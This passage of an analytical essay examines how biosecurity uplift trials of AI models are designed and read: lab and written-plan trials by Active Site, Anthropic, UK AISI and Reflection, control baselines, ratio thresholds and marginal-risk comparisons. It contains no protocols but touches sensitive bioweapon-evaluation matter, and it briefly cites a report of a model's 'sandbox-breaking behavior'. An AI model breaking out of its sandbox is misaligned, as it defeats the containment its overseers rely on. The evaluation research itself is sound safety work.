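Motivation might matter too. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that hourly pay doesn't reproduce the determination of someone who wants to do harm. Hong and colleagues also paid a bonus for completing the protocol, though this may have rewarded people for staying to the end rather than for succeeding. More determined participants might have got more help from the models, but also from YouTube, so it is hard to say how the difference between the groups would have changed.

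The other explanation is that the models were often wrong. In the conversations that Hong and colleagues examined, the models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture. For cloning, participants needed the models to analyse DNA sequences and choose the right components, and the models frequently made mistakes. Between the second and the eighth week, the assisted group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the controls became more convinced that models would have helped.

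The pattern across tasks fits this explanation better than the idea that chatbots can't teach manual skills. AI showed its clearest benefit in cell culture, which depends heavily on careful handling and a trained eye. It showed no benefit in choosing the components for cloning, which is desk work that ought to suit a chatbot. If manual skill had been the only obstacle, the results should have been closer to the reverse. Still, cloning also involves plenty of handwork, and the differences between tasks are uncertain, so this evidence is only suggestive.

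A later SecureBio and RAND analysis of the transcripts supports this. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and that tacit knowledge was therefore not the only barrier. It contrasts a mid-2025 model that recommended the wrong DNA fragments and assembly method with a 2026 model that recommended the right ones.

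o3 beat most virologists on questions that an expert had written, with the possible answers listed. But the same generation of models gave poor advice when a beginner had to describe the problem and the answer had to be exactly right. When novices follow wrong advice closely, the problem is the model's ability on that task, which was lower than the benchmark score suggested, rather than the novices' failure to use it.

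Luca Righetti, who co-wrote the trial report and wrote METR's post about it, thinks trials like this may understate what a model can do in the real world. Many people are slow to learn how to use AI well, and outside developers can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. He still concludes that the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks alone.

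Righetti also values the trial for its control group. How well novices would do without AI had been a major point of disagreement, with the virologists at 30% and the superforecasters at 8%. He argues that having a measured baseline would make a gain of 15 percentage points in a later trial much easier to interpret. The baseline applies to a fully equipped laboratory where participants never had to obtain materials or join the tasks into one project. Somebody starting from nothing would face more obstacles, and the trial doesn't measure whether AI would help with those.

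The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and Righetti notes that four new frontier models appeared while it was running. In their second survey, the forecasters expected a 7% success rate with AI if the same trial were run in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. These are small increases from the trial's 5.2%, and they look low if bad advice was a large part of what held the novices back. Better advice would help less if the main problem was the laboratory work itself.

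## Anthropic and UK AISI trials that score written plans

Active Site's laboratory trial lasted eight weeks, but a trial that scores written plans takes a few days, so a developer can repeat it with each major model. Anthropic has run several such trials and reports the results in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models. Participants write a plan or protocol without handling biological material, and specialists mark it against a rubric. Anthropic concedes that these trials are weak proxies for real attempts, which also depend on tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence.

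### Novices with Claude Opus 4

The May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes groups of 8 to 10 people who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had Claude Opus 4 or the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, with the safeguards removed. Anthropic hired the participants through two outside companies and calls them novices. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

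The control group averaged 25% ± 13%. Participants with Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%, 2.53 times the control average, and those with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% ± 11%, 1.70 times the control average. Every participant made at least one critical error.

The ratios are much less certain than their two decimal places suggest. If ±13 is the standard deviation among about nine people, the 95% interval for the Opus 4 ratio is roughly 1.8 to 3.6. If ±13 is already a 95% margin on the average, the interval is about 1.4 to 4.4. Opus 4 very probably helped in either case, but the trial can't establish by how much.

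### Experts in both groups

The trial Anthropic reports for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, used different people and a different task. Biologists with PhD-level training wrote a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. According to Anthropic's later card for Claude Mythos Preview, ten of them had Opus 4.5 and eleven had only the internet, and each person had 16 hours spread over four days. The assisted group averaged 0.668 out of 1, which was 1.97 times the control group's average. The control average was therefore about 0.34.

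The Opus 4.5 trial has experts in both groups, so expertise is roughly constant and the difference between the groups is what the model adds to it. OpenAI's 2024 trial used its biologists in the same way. On the VCT, a virology benchmark, experts instead set the score for the model to beat.

The Opus 4 card also has an example of the benchmark role. Deloitte staff wrote 33 questions about biological weapons, and in 2024 people at three levels, from science graduates to specialists with doctorates, provided baselines by answering them. Anthropic would have been concerned if the model had matched or beaten the experts on more than 80% of the questions. Opus 4 did better than the experts on 17 of the 33. Anthropic used the model's own score as a proxy for that of an "uplifted novice", which assumes that M − A is zero. Zhang and colleagues' novices scored well below the best models on several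 tests, so this assumption probably overstates what a novice would achieve, which is a reasonable direction to err in when the aim is to rule out a danger.

When experts form the control group, their score is also an expert baseline, since they have the internet but no AI. E and C are then the same number, and the identity shrinks to

$$M - E = (A - C) + (M - A)$$

The model's margin over experts and its uplift for experts now differ only by how much better or worse experts with the model do than the model alone. If experts with the model do as well as the model alone, the two figures are equal.

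The Mythos Preview trial, from April 2026, comes close to that case. PhD-level biologists with no background in biological weapons or defence wrote a protocol for producing a virus from synthetic DNA. Six had only the internet, ten also had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview do the task alone five times, with a wider set of tools. Graders used a 96-point rubric that included 18 checks for critical failures, each enough to ruin the procedure.

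The biologists with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the model alone averaged 4.0. The model's five protocols scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of those that people wrote with its help. The model alone therefore did at least as well as the biologists who used it, and a doctorate in biology added little to what the model could do by itself. Comparing the model directly with the unaided biologists, as a benchmark does, would have given much the same result as the trial.

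The agreement holds only for this kind of expert, though. The participants were biologists, but not necessarily specialists in the virus. A stronger expert group would have lowered the model's margin and might also have raised or lowered the uplift.

### How the Mythos Preview result should be read

Anthropic reports that people with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the controls, but the card gives the average scores only in a chart, and readings of the chart differ. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card's evaluations, puts the controls at 0.27 and the model alone at 0.68. Another reading puts the controls at 0.37 and people with Mythos Preview at 0.64.

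The 0.10 gap between the two control figures considerably changes the estimated uplift. If the assisted group scored 0.64, its score was 1.7 times the higher control figure and 2.4 times the lower. The uncertainty in the control average is at least as large as this gap, because the control group had only six people. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% margin on the average would be about 16 points.

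The results for the other models also show how noisy these trials are. People with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, compared with 5.6 for people with the older Opus 4.5 in the earlier trial. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours of work over four days instead of three, which may have helped, but the groups are just as likely to have differed by chance.

A score of 0.64 measures partial progress towards a working protocol, not a 64% chance of success. No participant wrote a complete protocol, and only two had fewer than four critical failures. If the graders had marked each protocol as workable or not, both groups would have scored zero and the trial would have measured no uplift. Partial marks avoid the floor effect that affected the laboratory trial, but most of the progress they measure has no practical value until the last critical failure is fixed.

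Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic said that an average below 4.5 critical failures in the assisted group would be an important signal. The group using Opus 4.5 averaged more than that, with 5.8 reported in the model's own card and 5.6 in the later card. The group using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which is below 4.5 but well above the stricter benchmark of fewer than 1.8 that Anthropic had set by then.

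There is a good argument for the stricter number. Suppose that each of the 18 checks fails independently with the same probability f. The chance of a protocol with no critical failure is

$$P(\text{no critical failure}) = (1 - f)^{18}$$

At an average of 4.5 failures, f is 25% and the chance of a protocol with no failures is about 0.6%. At 1.8 failures, f is 10% and the chance is 15%. These figures are rough because steps don't fail independently, and someone who misunderstands one step will often get related steps wrong. On these figures, a model would have crossed the old benchmark, which Anthropic called highly conservative at the time, when almost every protocol was still useless. A developer that replaces a threshold shortly before a model would have crossed it should still explain the change.

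### Why a ratio depends on the control group

Taking the 0.37 and 0.64 reading as an example, the same improvement can be described in three ways. It is a 1.7-fold increase, a gain of 27 points, and 43% of the distance between the controls and a perfect score. The last figure is the normalisation that Justen used for models, applied here to people:

$$\text{share of distance covered} = \frac{A - C}{1 - C}$$

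If a weaker control group had scored 0.10 and the model had again added 27 points, the ratio would have been 3.7, but the assisted group would have covered only 30% of the distance to a score of 1.0. The model would look more than twice as helpful by the ratio but less helpful by the share of the distance covered.

Anthropic's trials show this with real numbers. The control scores for the PhD-level participants in this table follow from the published averages and ratios.

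| Participants and model | Control | Assisted | Ratio | Gain in points | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, Sonnet 4 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 1.70 | 17 | 23% |
| Novices, Opus 4 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 2.53 | 38 | 51% |
| PhD level, Sonnet 3.7 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 1.32 | 10 | 14% |
| PhD level, Opus 4 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.82 | 22 | 31% |
| PhD level, Opus 4.5 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 1.97 | 33 | 50% |

From Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, the ratio for PhD-level participants rose by only 8%, while the gain in points rose by nearly half. The ratio rose less because its denominator is the control group's score, which was higher in the Opus 4.5 trial. Anthropic attributes the higher control score to the longer trial, which gave participants four days instead of two.

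This matters because Anthropic had preregistered an uplift ratio above 2 as an important signal, and Opus 4.5 had a ratio of 1.97. With controls at 0.339, a ratio of 2 would have required an assisted score of 0.678, one percentage point above the actual 0.668. Against the Opus 4 trial's controls, the same assisted score would have given a ratio of 2.4, but Anthropic was right not to make that comparison, since those controls had less time. With about ten people in each group, a ratio of 1.97 is statistically indistinguishable from 2. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 1.5 to 2.6.

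A more basic problem with the Opus 4 trial was that its upper threshold could not be reached. Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable, and a ratio of 5 or a "raw uplift" of 0.8 a sign of significant additional risk. The controls scored 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone with Claude would have given a ratio of 4. If raw uplift means the difference between the two scores, it could not have exceeded 0.75. Both versions of the threshold can be reached only if the controls score 20% or less.

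The lower threshold, a ratio of 2.8, was usable because it corresponds to an assisted score of 70%. Anthropic judged Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 too close to that threshold to rule out the danger, and this contributed to its decision to activate AI Safety Level 3. Treating 2.53 as a pass would have been a mistake, because the interval around it easily includes 2.8.

Anthropic defines the counterfactual relative to the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. A control group that searches today's web has somewhat better resources, which raises C and lowers the ratio. If the ratio threshold stays fixed while the web improves, it becomes harder to reach every year, even if the model's users do just as well. One remedy is to limit controls to older online resources.

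The difference in points isn't always the right measure. An increase from 0.05 to 0.15 may matter more than one from 0.80 to 0.90 if the first increase includes the hardest steps. But readers can calculate all three measures from the two average scores, and they can't recover either score from the ratio alone.

### Newer trials without a control group

The later cards rely less on controls. For Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026, Anthropic reports only one human trial with an internet-only group, a chemistry trial in which seven chemists with doctorates had the model and three did not. Anthropic found significant uplift but published no scores, so readers can't check the size of the effect or its uncertainty. The equivalent biology trial had no such group. All five teams, each with a biologist, an operations specialist and an experienced user of language models, had Mythos 5. They reported moderate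 to high uplift on most steps, though every plan had critical gaps.

Another exercise in the same card compared specialists with generalists, all of whom had access to Mythos 5. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams outscored all the specialist teams, and Anthropic suggests that access to the model made up for the difference in specialist knowledge.

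That may be true, but the exercise doesn't show that there was a difference to nullify. Every team had the model, so the exercise measured neither uplift nor a margin over experts. If all six teams were equally good, two generalist teams would take the top two places by chance one time in five. The result does make it less likely that specialists keep a large advantage over generalists when both have Mythos 5, which is useful evidence on whether the model can replace rare expertise.

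Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, averaging 72.5. These expert estimates take the place of a control group. Estimating takes fewer resources than running a control group and allows tasks that would be too long for one, but the estimates can be badly wrong. The median forecaster for the laboratory trial expected nearly twice as many unaided novices to complete the core tasks as actually did.

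The newest card with a human exercise is for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. The blogger thezvi quotes its main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Sixteen participants worked on a scenario involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and 13 of them thought they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model. Another sixteen worked on a scenario involving rare earths, and 14 of them thought the same. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for those written with Claude Opus 5.5. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

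The estimates can't be compared as a trend because the tasks changed between June and November. Mythos 5's 72.5 days would otherwise suggest that the models became much less useful over that period. The participants' own opinions are even weaker evidence, since a satisfied team in RAND's earlier trial had produced one of the worst plans. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of the company's threshold for novel weapons, but asks how high a number would have met it. A ratio with a set threshold, even a flawed one, at least made that clear in advance.

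Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2, the widely available version of the same model, blocks most biology research tasks and passes those requests to Claude Opus 5. A trial with Mythos therefore shows what someone might gain if the safeguards failed or didn't apply, rather than what the public can get from Fable 5.2.

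### One institute, two comparisons

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published comparisons with both expert baselines and internet-only controls in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The best models were up to 90% better than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Novices with AI were almost five times as likely as novices with only the internet to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus.

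In the earlier notation, M/E is up to 1.9 and A/C is nearly 5. The effect looks larger against internet-only novices than against experts, as expected from the identity. But the two ratios can't be combined to show how much of the model's lead the novices kept, because M/E comes from diagnosing what went wrong in an experiment and A/C comes from writing a protocol from scratch. The M/E figure is also the models' best result, while the A/C figure is an average effect.

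The "almost five times" figure is also hard to interpret without the control group's success rate. Five times a 10% rate is 50%, but five times a 1% rate is only 5%. AISI's findings are consistent with the other studies of written plans, in which AI gave novices substantial help on paper. They don't conflict with the laboratory trial, in which having a good protocol was only the first step.

### Novices or experts

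Critics of novice trials argue that they test the wrong people, because experts know what to ask and can spot a bad answer, and so should benefit from a better model before beginners do. By the time a novice succeeds, models may already have been helping trained people for years. History gives this argument some support. People with graduate degrees led the biological programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and a senior biodefence researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States.

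Others defend novice trials because there are so many more novices. A simple version of the argument supposes that one person in a million would kill on a huge scale if they could. Among 300 million Americans, that is 300 people. Among 200,000 Americans with biology doctorates, it is 0.2. For a group of N people, of whom a fraction w are willing, the number of extra successes due to AI is

$$\text{extra successes} = N \times w \times (A - C)$$

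where A and C are now chances of real success with and without the model. With these numbers, a gain of 15 percentage points for the experts would add no more successes than a gain of 0.01 points for everyone else. The calculation also shows why risk depends on the difference between A and C and not on their ratio. A tenfold increase in a negligible chance can still be negligible.

The argument is sensitive to w, and the historical cases suggest that willingness may not be equally common in both groups, or at least that trained people are more likely to get far enough to be noticed. The argument also fails if the novices' gain is exactly zero, because 1,500 times zero is still zero. In Anthropic's trials, every plan had at least one critical failure, with or without AI.

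Several specialists who probed Mythos Preview independently told Anthropic that it helps most where the user knows least, although one warned that people may fail to notice errors outside their field. In the chemistry tests of Mythos 5, however, Anthropic found that users with more expertise got more out of the model. Both can be true, because novices may have the larger gain (A − C) from starting so low, while experts still reach the higher final level (A). If a working weapon requires getting past every critical failure, experts would get past them all first even if novices had gained more points.

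Expert trials therefore give earlier warning, while novice trials better show how many people a model could make dangerous. Anthropic needs both because one of its thresholds covers people with basic technical training and the other covers well-resourced teams with expert support. Yet in the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic uses the protocol trial with PhD-level biologists as evidence about known weapons, the category it defines in terms of people with undergraduate degrees. If the biologists can't write a complete protocol with the model's help, people with only undergraduate degrees probably can't either. But once the biologists succeed, the trial will no longer show whether people with only undergraduate degrees could too.

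People with a biology degree and a few specific gaps in their knowledge may be the most informative group to test, because they are more common than specialists and need less help than beginners. No published laboratory trial appears to have compared how such people, or experts, perform with and without AI.

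## Reflection's Beam report, which compares one AI model with another

Reflection's November 2026 technical report on Beam describes a human trial in which some novices used Beam and the others used Kimi K3, an earlier model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Nobody in the trial worked without AI. Reflection wanted to know whether Beam would help a would-be attacker more than a model that was already available.

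Both models are open-weight, so anyone can download their weights (the files that make up a model), modify them and run them on their own hardware. Reflection released Beam's weights on October 16, 2026 (Marshall, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, 2026). A developer can't recall weights once people have copies, so it has to judge the danger before release.

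### Twenty novices, three scores above zero

An outside firm recruited people with no more than an undergraduate education and no background in science or engineering. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3 in its strongest reasoning mode, and aliases hid which model was which. Each person had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Reflection chose a virus that scientists had already reconstructed because it wanted to test help with a known threat rather than with new research.

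A specialist marked the plans against 14 pass-or-fail items, weighted by importance. These items made up 80% of the score, and the other 20% depended on how far a plan got through the sequence of stages.

| Result | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Highest score | about 4 | 56 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |

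The person who scored 56 accounted for about 85% of the Kimi group's total. The other nine averaged about 1.1, so without that person the gap between the groups would shrink from 6.2 points to 0.7.

Even the full gap is weak evidence of a difference between the models. Only three of the 20 participants scored above zero. If the models were equally helpful, the two highest scorers would land in the same group 47% of the time, making the gap at least as wide as the one Reflection found. Reflection acknowledges that the result isn't statistically significant, but reads the scores as slight evidence that Beam is safer than Kimi K3. It concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift.

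That last conclusion is about uplift, but the trial had no internet-only group, so it has no C. Its scores aren't quite A either, because the participants with models had to rely solely on their assigned model and couldn't use the internet.

The low scores still put an upper limit on uplift. No control group can score below zero, so the average gain over any control group could have been at most 6.6 points with Kimi K3 and 0.4 with Beam. But ten people per group is too few to rely on those averages. One of the ten Kimi users scored 56, and the 95% interval for the share of similar novices who would do that well runs from under 1% to about 45%. No Beam user came close to that score, but the interval for Beam still extends to about 31%. The limit also applies only to people with five hours and no web access. Anthropic's novices, who had more time and could search the web, scored far higher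 with Claude Opus 4, though on a different rubric.

The score of 56 may be the most informative in the trial, because an attack needs only one person to succeed. Somebody with no scientific education, using only the chatbot Kimi K3, wrote a plan in an afternoon that earned more than half the marks. The same person might have done as well with a search engine, since accounts of the 1918 reconstruction are in the scientific literature. An internet-only group would have given some idea of how often people reach that score without a chatbot.

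### What Beam refused

If Beam really is less helpful than Kimi K3, lack of knowledge is probably not the reason. When Reflection tested the models without users, Beam scored 52.0% and Kimi K3 50.5% on the text-only questions of the revised VCT, and 61% and 60% respectively on the HPCT.

The two models differed much more in how often they refused dangerous requests. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* introduces a benchmark that checks whether models refuse dangerous biology requests while still answering harmless ones. In Reflection's tests, Beam refused 64.6% of the dangerous requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. If the version of Beam in the human trial refused about as often, its users may have scored lower because it refused to help them.

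That kind of safety may not last in an open-weight model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that users can weaken a model's protections by training it further, so a comparison at release doesn't settle how much harm could follow. OpenAI had tried to allow for this a year earlier. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how it tested its open model gpt-oss before and after training that maximised the model's biological capabilities. It then compared gpt-oss with other developers' open models, which had received no such training. That comparison makes gpt-oss look as dangerous as possible relative to its rivals, whereas Reflection's trial may understate Beam's relative danger if the model's refusals were holding its users back.

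### Marginal risk

Reflection's trial makes more sense as a test of marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as the added risk of releasing AI openly compared with the risk from existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. The safety report also notes that people often call studies of marginal risk "uplift studies", which may be why Reflection calls its comparison of two chatbots an "uplift trial".

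Reflection rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited" under its own safety framework. The rating means that the model does not materially expand threats relative to comparable open-weight models. A model could receive this rating because it helps nobody, or because it helps people only as much as the models they already have.

To separate those cases, let A_new be the score of people with the new model and A_old the score of people with an existing one. If every group does the same task and all have the internet, then

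$$A_{\text{new}} - C = (A_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{old}}) + (A_{\text{old}} - C)$$

The left side is the new model's uplift over the internet. The first term on the right is the new model's uplift over the existing model, and the second is the existing model's uplift over the internet. Reflection's trial estimates only the first term, and for people without internet access.

These invented scores show how far apart the two measures can be:

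| Invented case | Internet only | Existing model | New model | Gain over existing model | Uplift over internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weak models | 10 | 11 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Two strong models | 10 | 40 | 41 | 1 | 31 |
| Sudden advance | 10 | 11 | 41 | 30 | 31 |

A trial like Reflection's would give the same result for two weak models as for two strong ones. In both cases the new model adds one point, although novices with the strong models score about four times as much as novices with only the internet. An ordinary uplift trial of the new model would show a gain of 31 points both for two strong models and for a sudden advance, although the new release is responsible for nearly all of that gain only in the case of the sudden advance.

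*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises an early policy brief on marginal risk that proposed comparing open models with closed models or pre-existing technologies. The idea did not originally assume that the baseline included other open models. A later paper turned it into six steps, one of which is to analyse the risk that would exist without any open models. Reflection's comparison leaves out that step because it assumes Kimi K3 already exists.

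### The case for comparing with existing models

Someone who wants to misuse an open model can already download Kimi K3. If Beam would help them no more than Kimi K3 does, withholding it protects nobody from them and deprives everyone else of a useful model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues more generally that a release adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. SecureBio similarly notes that even the strongest safeguards on closed models provide little practical security if capable and permissive open models exist.

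Comparing two models is also easier than estimating the total risk from one. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) observe in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate that risk reliably. A developer can instead test whether people do better with its model than with another.

The argument assumes that attackers could and would use the other model, which isn't always true. Williams and colleagues list conditions that must hold for misuse risk to stay the same when a company lowers its safeguards to match a competitor's, and most of them also apply to a new open release. Attackers would have to know about the dangerous alternative and be able to switch to it easily. Beam has 501 billion parameters, while Moonshot puts Kimi K3's successor in the 3-trillion class. A much smaller model needs less hardware, so some people might be able to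 run Beam privately but not the newest Kimi. Equal trial scores wouldn't capture that difference in access.

Attackers would also have to gain nothing from using both models together. Reflection gave each participant only one model, so its trial measured the effect of replacing Kimi K3 with Beam, not what Beam adds for someone who already has Kimi K3.

### How small steps add up

A more serious objection is that small increases add up when every developer uses the same argument. Suppose internet-only novices score 10 and each new model raises the score by three points over the last. If developers treat any increase below five points as immaterial, they can approve ten releases in a row. Novices with the tenth model would score 40, yet no developer would have reported a material increase. In practice the steps would be even harder to notice, because a trial with ten people per group has little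 chance of detecting a true difference of three points.

The *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. It proposes setting a tolerable level of total risk first and then checking marginal increases against it. That seems right, but it requires measuring the total risk from time to time, which a series of comparisons between models doesn't do.

The comparison model also keeps changing. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and planned to publish its weights by November 4. The next developer could compare its model with a newer Kimi than Reflection did. Moonshot applies similar reasoning to hacking. It said it aims not to release weights that would extend the "absolute frontier" of cyber capability, and it removed cyber-related data from the model's training. K3.1 Pro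 still outperformed its predecessor on the company's own cyber benchmark.

Some company policies make the problem worse by basing their thresholds on whether one particular model is indispensable. Under Meta's 2025 framework, as Williams and colleagues quote it, a model reached the critical threshold only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two models could each enable the same attack, neither would meet that definition. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all of them liable.

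A developer can make both comparisons. In *gpt oss*, OpenAI asked whether gpt-oss could reach the company's "High" capability level and, separately, whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful counterfactual uplift towards creating known threats. A model could match its rivals and still not reach that level.

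The comparison with Kimi K3 is the more relevant one for a decision about one release, provided that it is precise enough to detect a difference that matters. It is nearly useless to a government deciding whether to tighten controls on DNA orders or stockpile vaccines. The government needs to know how much all the available models together have changed what novices can do, including models released before anybody ran a trial.

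### An internet that already contains AI

The internet-only control is meant to supply that missing comparison, but it is becoming harder to define. Search engines now put AI answers above their results, and more and more web pages contain AI-written text. McCaslin and colleagues warn that both can expose a control group to AI. Participants in the control group may also use a chatbot at home, or hear a chatbot's advice from someone in the assisted group.

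Researchers, including Active Site and Zhang and colleagues, have kept search engines' AI features away from controls. But filters that remove chatbots still leave AI-written text on ordinary web pages. If that text is useful, C rises and the measured uplift understates what AI as a whole has contributed. If much of it is wrong or crowds out better sources, C could fall, and AI would look more helpful partly because AI-written text had made searching worse.

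The other approach is to limit the control group to older resources. McCaslin and colleagues cite Anthropic's phrase "2023 level online resources" as an example of a control meant to exclude AI influence. The date is ambiguous because GPT-4 came out in March 2023. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* uses 2023-level technology as an example of a "pre-AI" baseline, one without modern AI systems, but Williams and colleagues describe a baseline in which people have the models available in 2023. Comparison with a control group that had those models would measure the effect of AI progress since 2023, which could be much smaller than the full effect of AI.

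An old internet also lacks the papers, videos and forum posts that people have published since. If the controls search the web of 2023 while the assisted group searches today's, some of the difference between the groups will come from those newer human sources. Giving both groups the old web avoids this, but it tests the model in conditions that no longer exist.

| Control group has | Assisted group has | What the difference estimates |
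|---|---|---|
| 2023 web without AI | 2023 web and a new model | The effect of AI on someone with older resources |
| 2023 web without AI | Today's web and a new model | The model plus everything else that has changed online |
| Today's web, AI tools blocked | The same web and a new model | The effect of using a model directly |
| Today's web with its AI features | The same web and a new model | What the model adds to the AI that people meet while searching |
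| Today's web and an existing model | Today's web and a new model | The effect of replacing one model with another |

The designs near the top of the table come closest to estimating the effect of AI itself, and the last estimates the effect of adding one more model today. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Williams et al.) finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which kind of baseline they refer to. In the examples it quotes, Amazon's baseline is existing tools such as internet search, while Microsoft's also includes open-weight models.

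If researchers leave AI search features on, the internet-only control gradually becomes a comparison between AI models, like Reflection's. In an invented example with two strong models, internet-only novices score 10 and people with the new model score 41, an uplift of 31 points. If AI answers in search results raise the control score to 25, uplift falls to 16 points. If those answers become as good as the existing model, the control score rises to 40 and uplift falls to one point, even though people with the new model still score 41.

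Reports should therefore state when control scores were measured. The control group's results in Active Site's 2025 laboratory trial can serve as a baseline for later trials, as Righetti hoped, only as long as novices without a chatbot can still find roughly the same help online.

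## Study designs that would put both methods on one scale

To separate the effect of the baseline from everything else, researchers would have to give one task to novices and experts, some with AI models and some with only the internet, and to a model working alone. Everyone would have the same time limit, and graders would mark each answer without knowing who or what had produced it. This is a crossed design, because it combines both levels of expertise with both levels of access. Calling the score of experts with AI E_AI, the five cells are:

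| Who attempts the task | Score | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with only the internet | C | The starting point for novice uplift |
| Novices with AI | A | A − C, uplift for novices |
| Experts with only the internet | E | E − C, the gap between experts and novices without AI |
| Experts with AI | E_AI | E_AI − E, uplift for experts, and E_AI − A, the gap that remains when both have AI |
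| Model alone | M | M − E, the margin over experts, and M − A, what novices fail to get out of the model |

Every term in the identity would then be known, and task differences couldn't explain any of the gap between a benchmark margin and an uplift figure.

To measure the effect of the task, a study could have the same people write a plan for a laboratory problem and then attempt the problem by hand. If AI raised the plans' marks but not the success rate at the bench, the likely cause would be the difference between writing and doing. The practical half would have no M unless a robot or technician followed the model's instructions exactly.

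Because researchers can randomly assign access to AI but not expertise, A − C and E_AI − E would be causal effects, while E − C would also include any other differences between the two groups, such as age or motivation. The model tested alone should have the same tools as the model that participants use. Chan and colleagues note that software built around a model can raise its performance, which would distort M − A if only one side had it.

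### Which cells each study filled

No study covered here filled all five cells on one task.

| Study | C | A | E | E_AI | M | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT and similar benchmarks | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | Experts answered only some questions |
| GPQA | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes | Nobody used a model |
| ABC-Bench | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | People and models had different instructions |
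| RAND, 2024 | Mixed | Mixed | – | – | – | Teams combined novices and specialists |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Students and experts used different versions of GPT-4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Some tests | – | Yes | Experts had less time |
| Hong and colleagues | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Very few completions |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Five people per group |
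| Amazon | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Experts only graded |
| Anthropic, Opus 4 novices | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | 8 to 10 people per group |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | No novices |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | No novices |
| UK AISI | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | C and A come from a different task than E and M |
| Reflection, Beam | – | Two models | – | – | Other tests | No internet access |

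OpenAI's trial lacked only M, the cheapest cell to fill because it requires no participants. Anthropic's Mythos Preview trial lacked only novices, who are easier to recruit than the experts it already had. Zhang and colleagues' study lacked experts with AI, which is the expensive cell to fill.

### Two cheaper steps

Benchmark developers could begin by testing internet-only novices on existing questions. They would then have C as well as E and M, and could calculate M − C, the most that novices could gain from the model if they never scored higher than it does alone.

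Suppose two novices attempt each of 60 questions, with 30 minutes per attempt. That takes 60 hours, or $1,500 in wages at an assumed $25 an hour. The experts had at most half an hour, which is probably long enough for novices, because the controls in Zhang and colleagues' study hardly improved after their first half-hour. If the true score is 5%, 120 answers give a margin of error of about four points, provided the answers come from many different people.

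On the VCT, novices should also attempt the questions that the web-search filter removed, since leaving them out lowers C.

The other step is to add a small group of experts to a laboratory trial. Nobody knows how many trained biologists would have completed Hong and colleagues' core sequence under the same rules, with no protocols, no colleagues and a fixed stock of materials. If eight out of ten did, the 95% interval for the expert success rate would run from 44% to 97%, far above the novices' 6.6%, leaving a large gap that AI could help close. If only one or two did, the trial's conditions would account for much of the difficulty, and a finding of no uplift would be much less reassuring about the models.

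In the Los Alamos pilot, a laboratory technician completed the task with the supplied materials before any volunteer tried it. This is a useful way to check that a task is possible, but it doesn't show how often trained people succeed when they have to find their own method online.

### Experts, money and changing models

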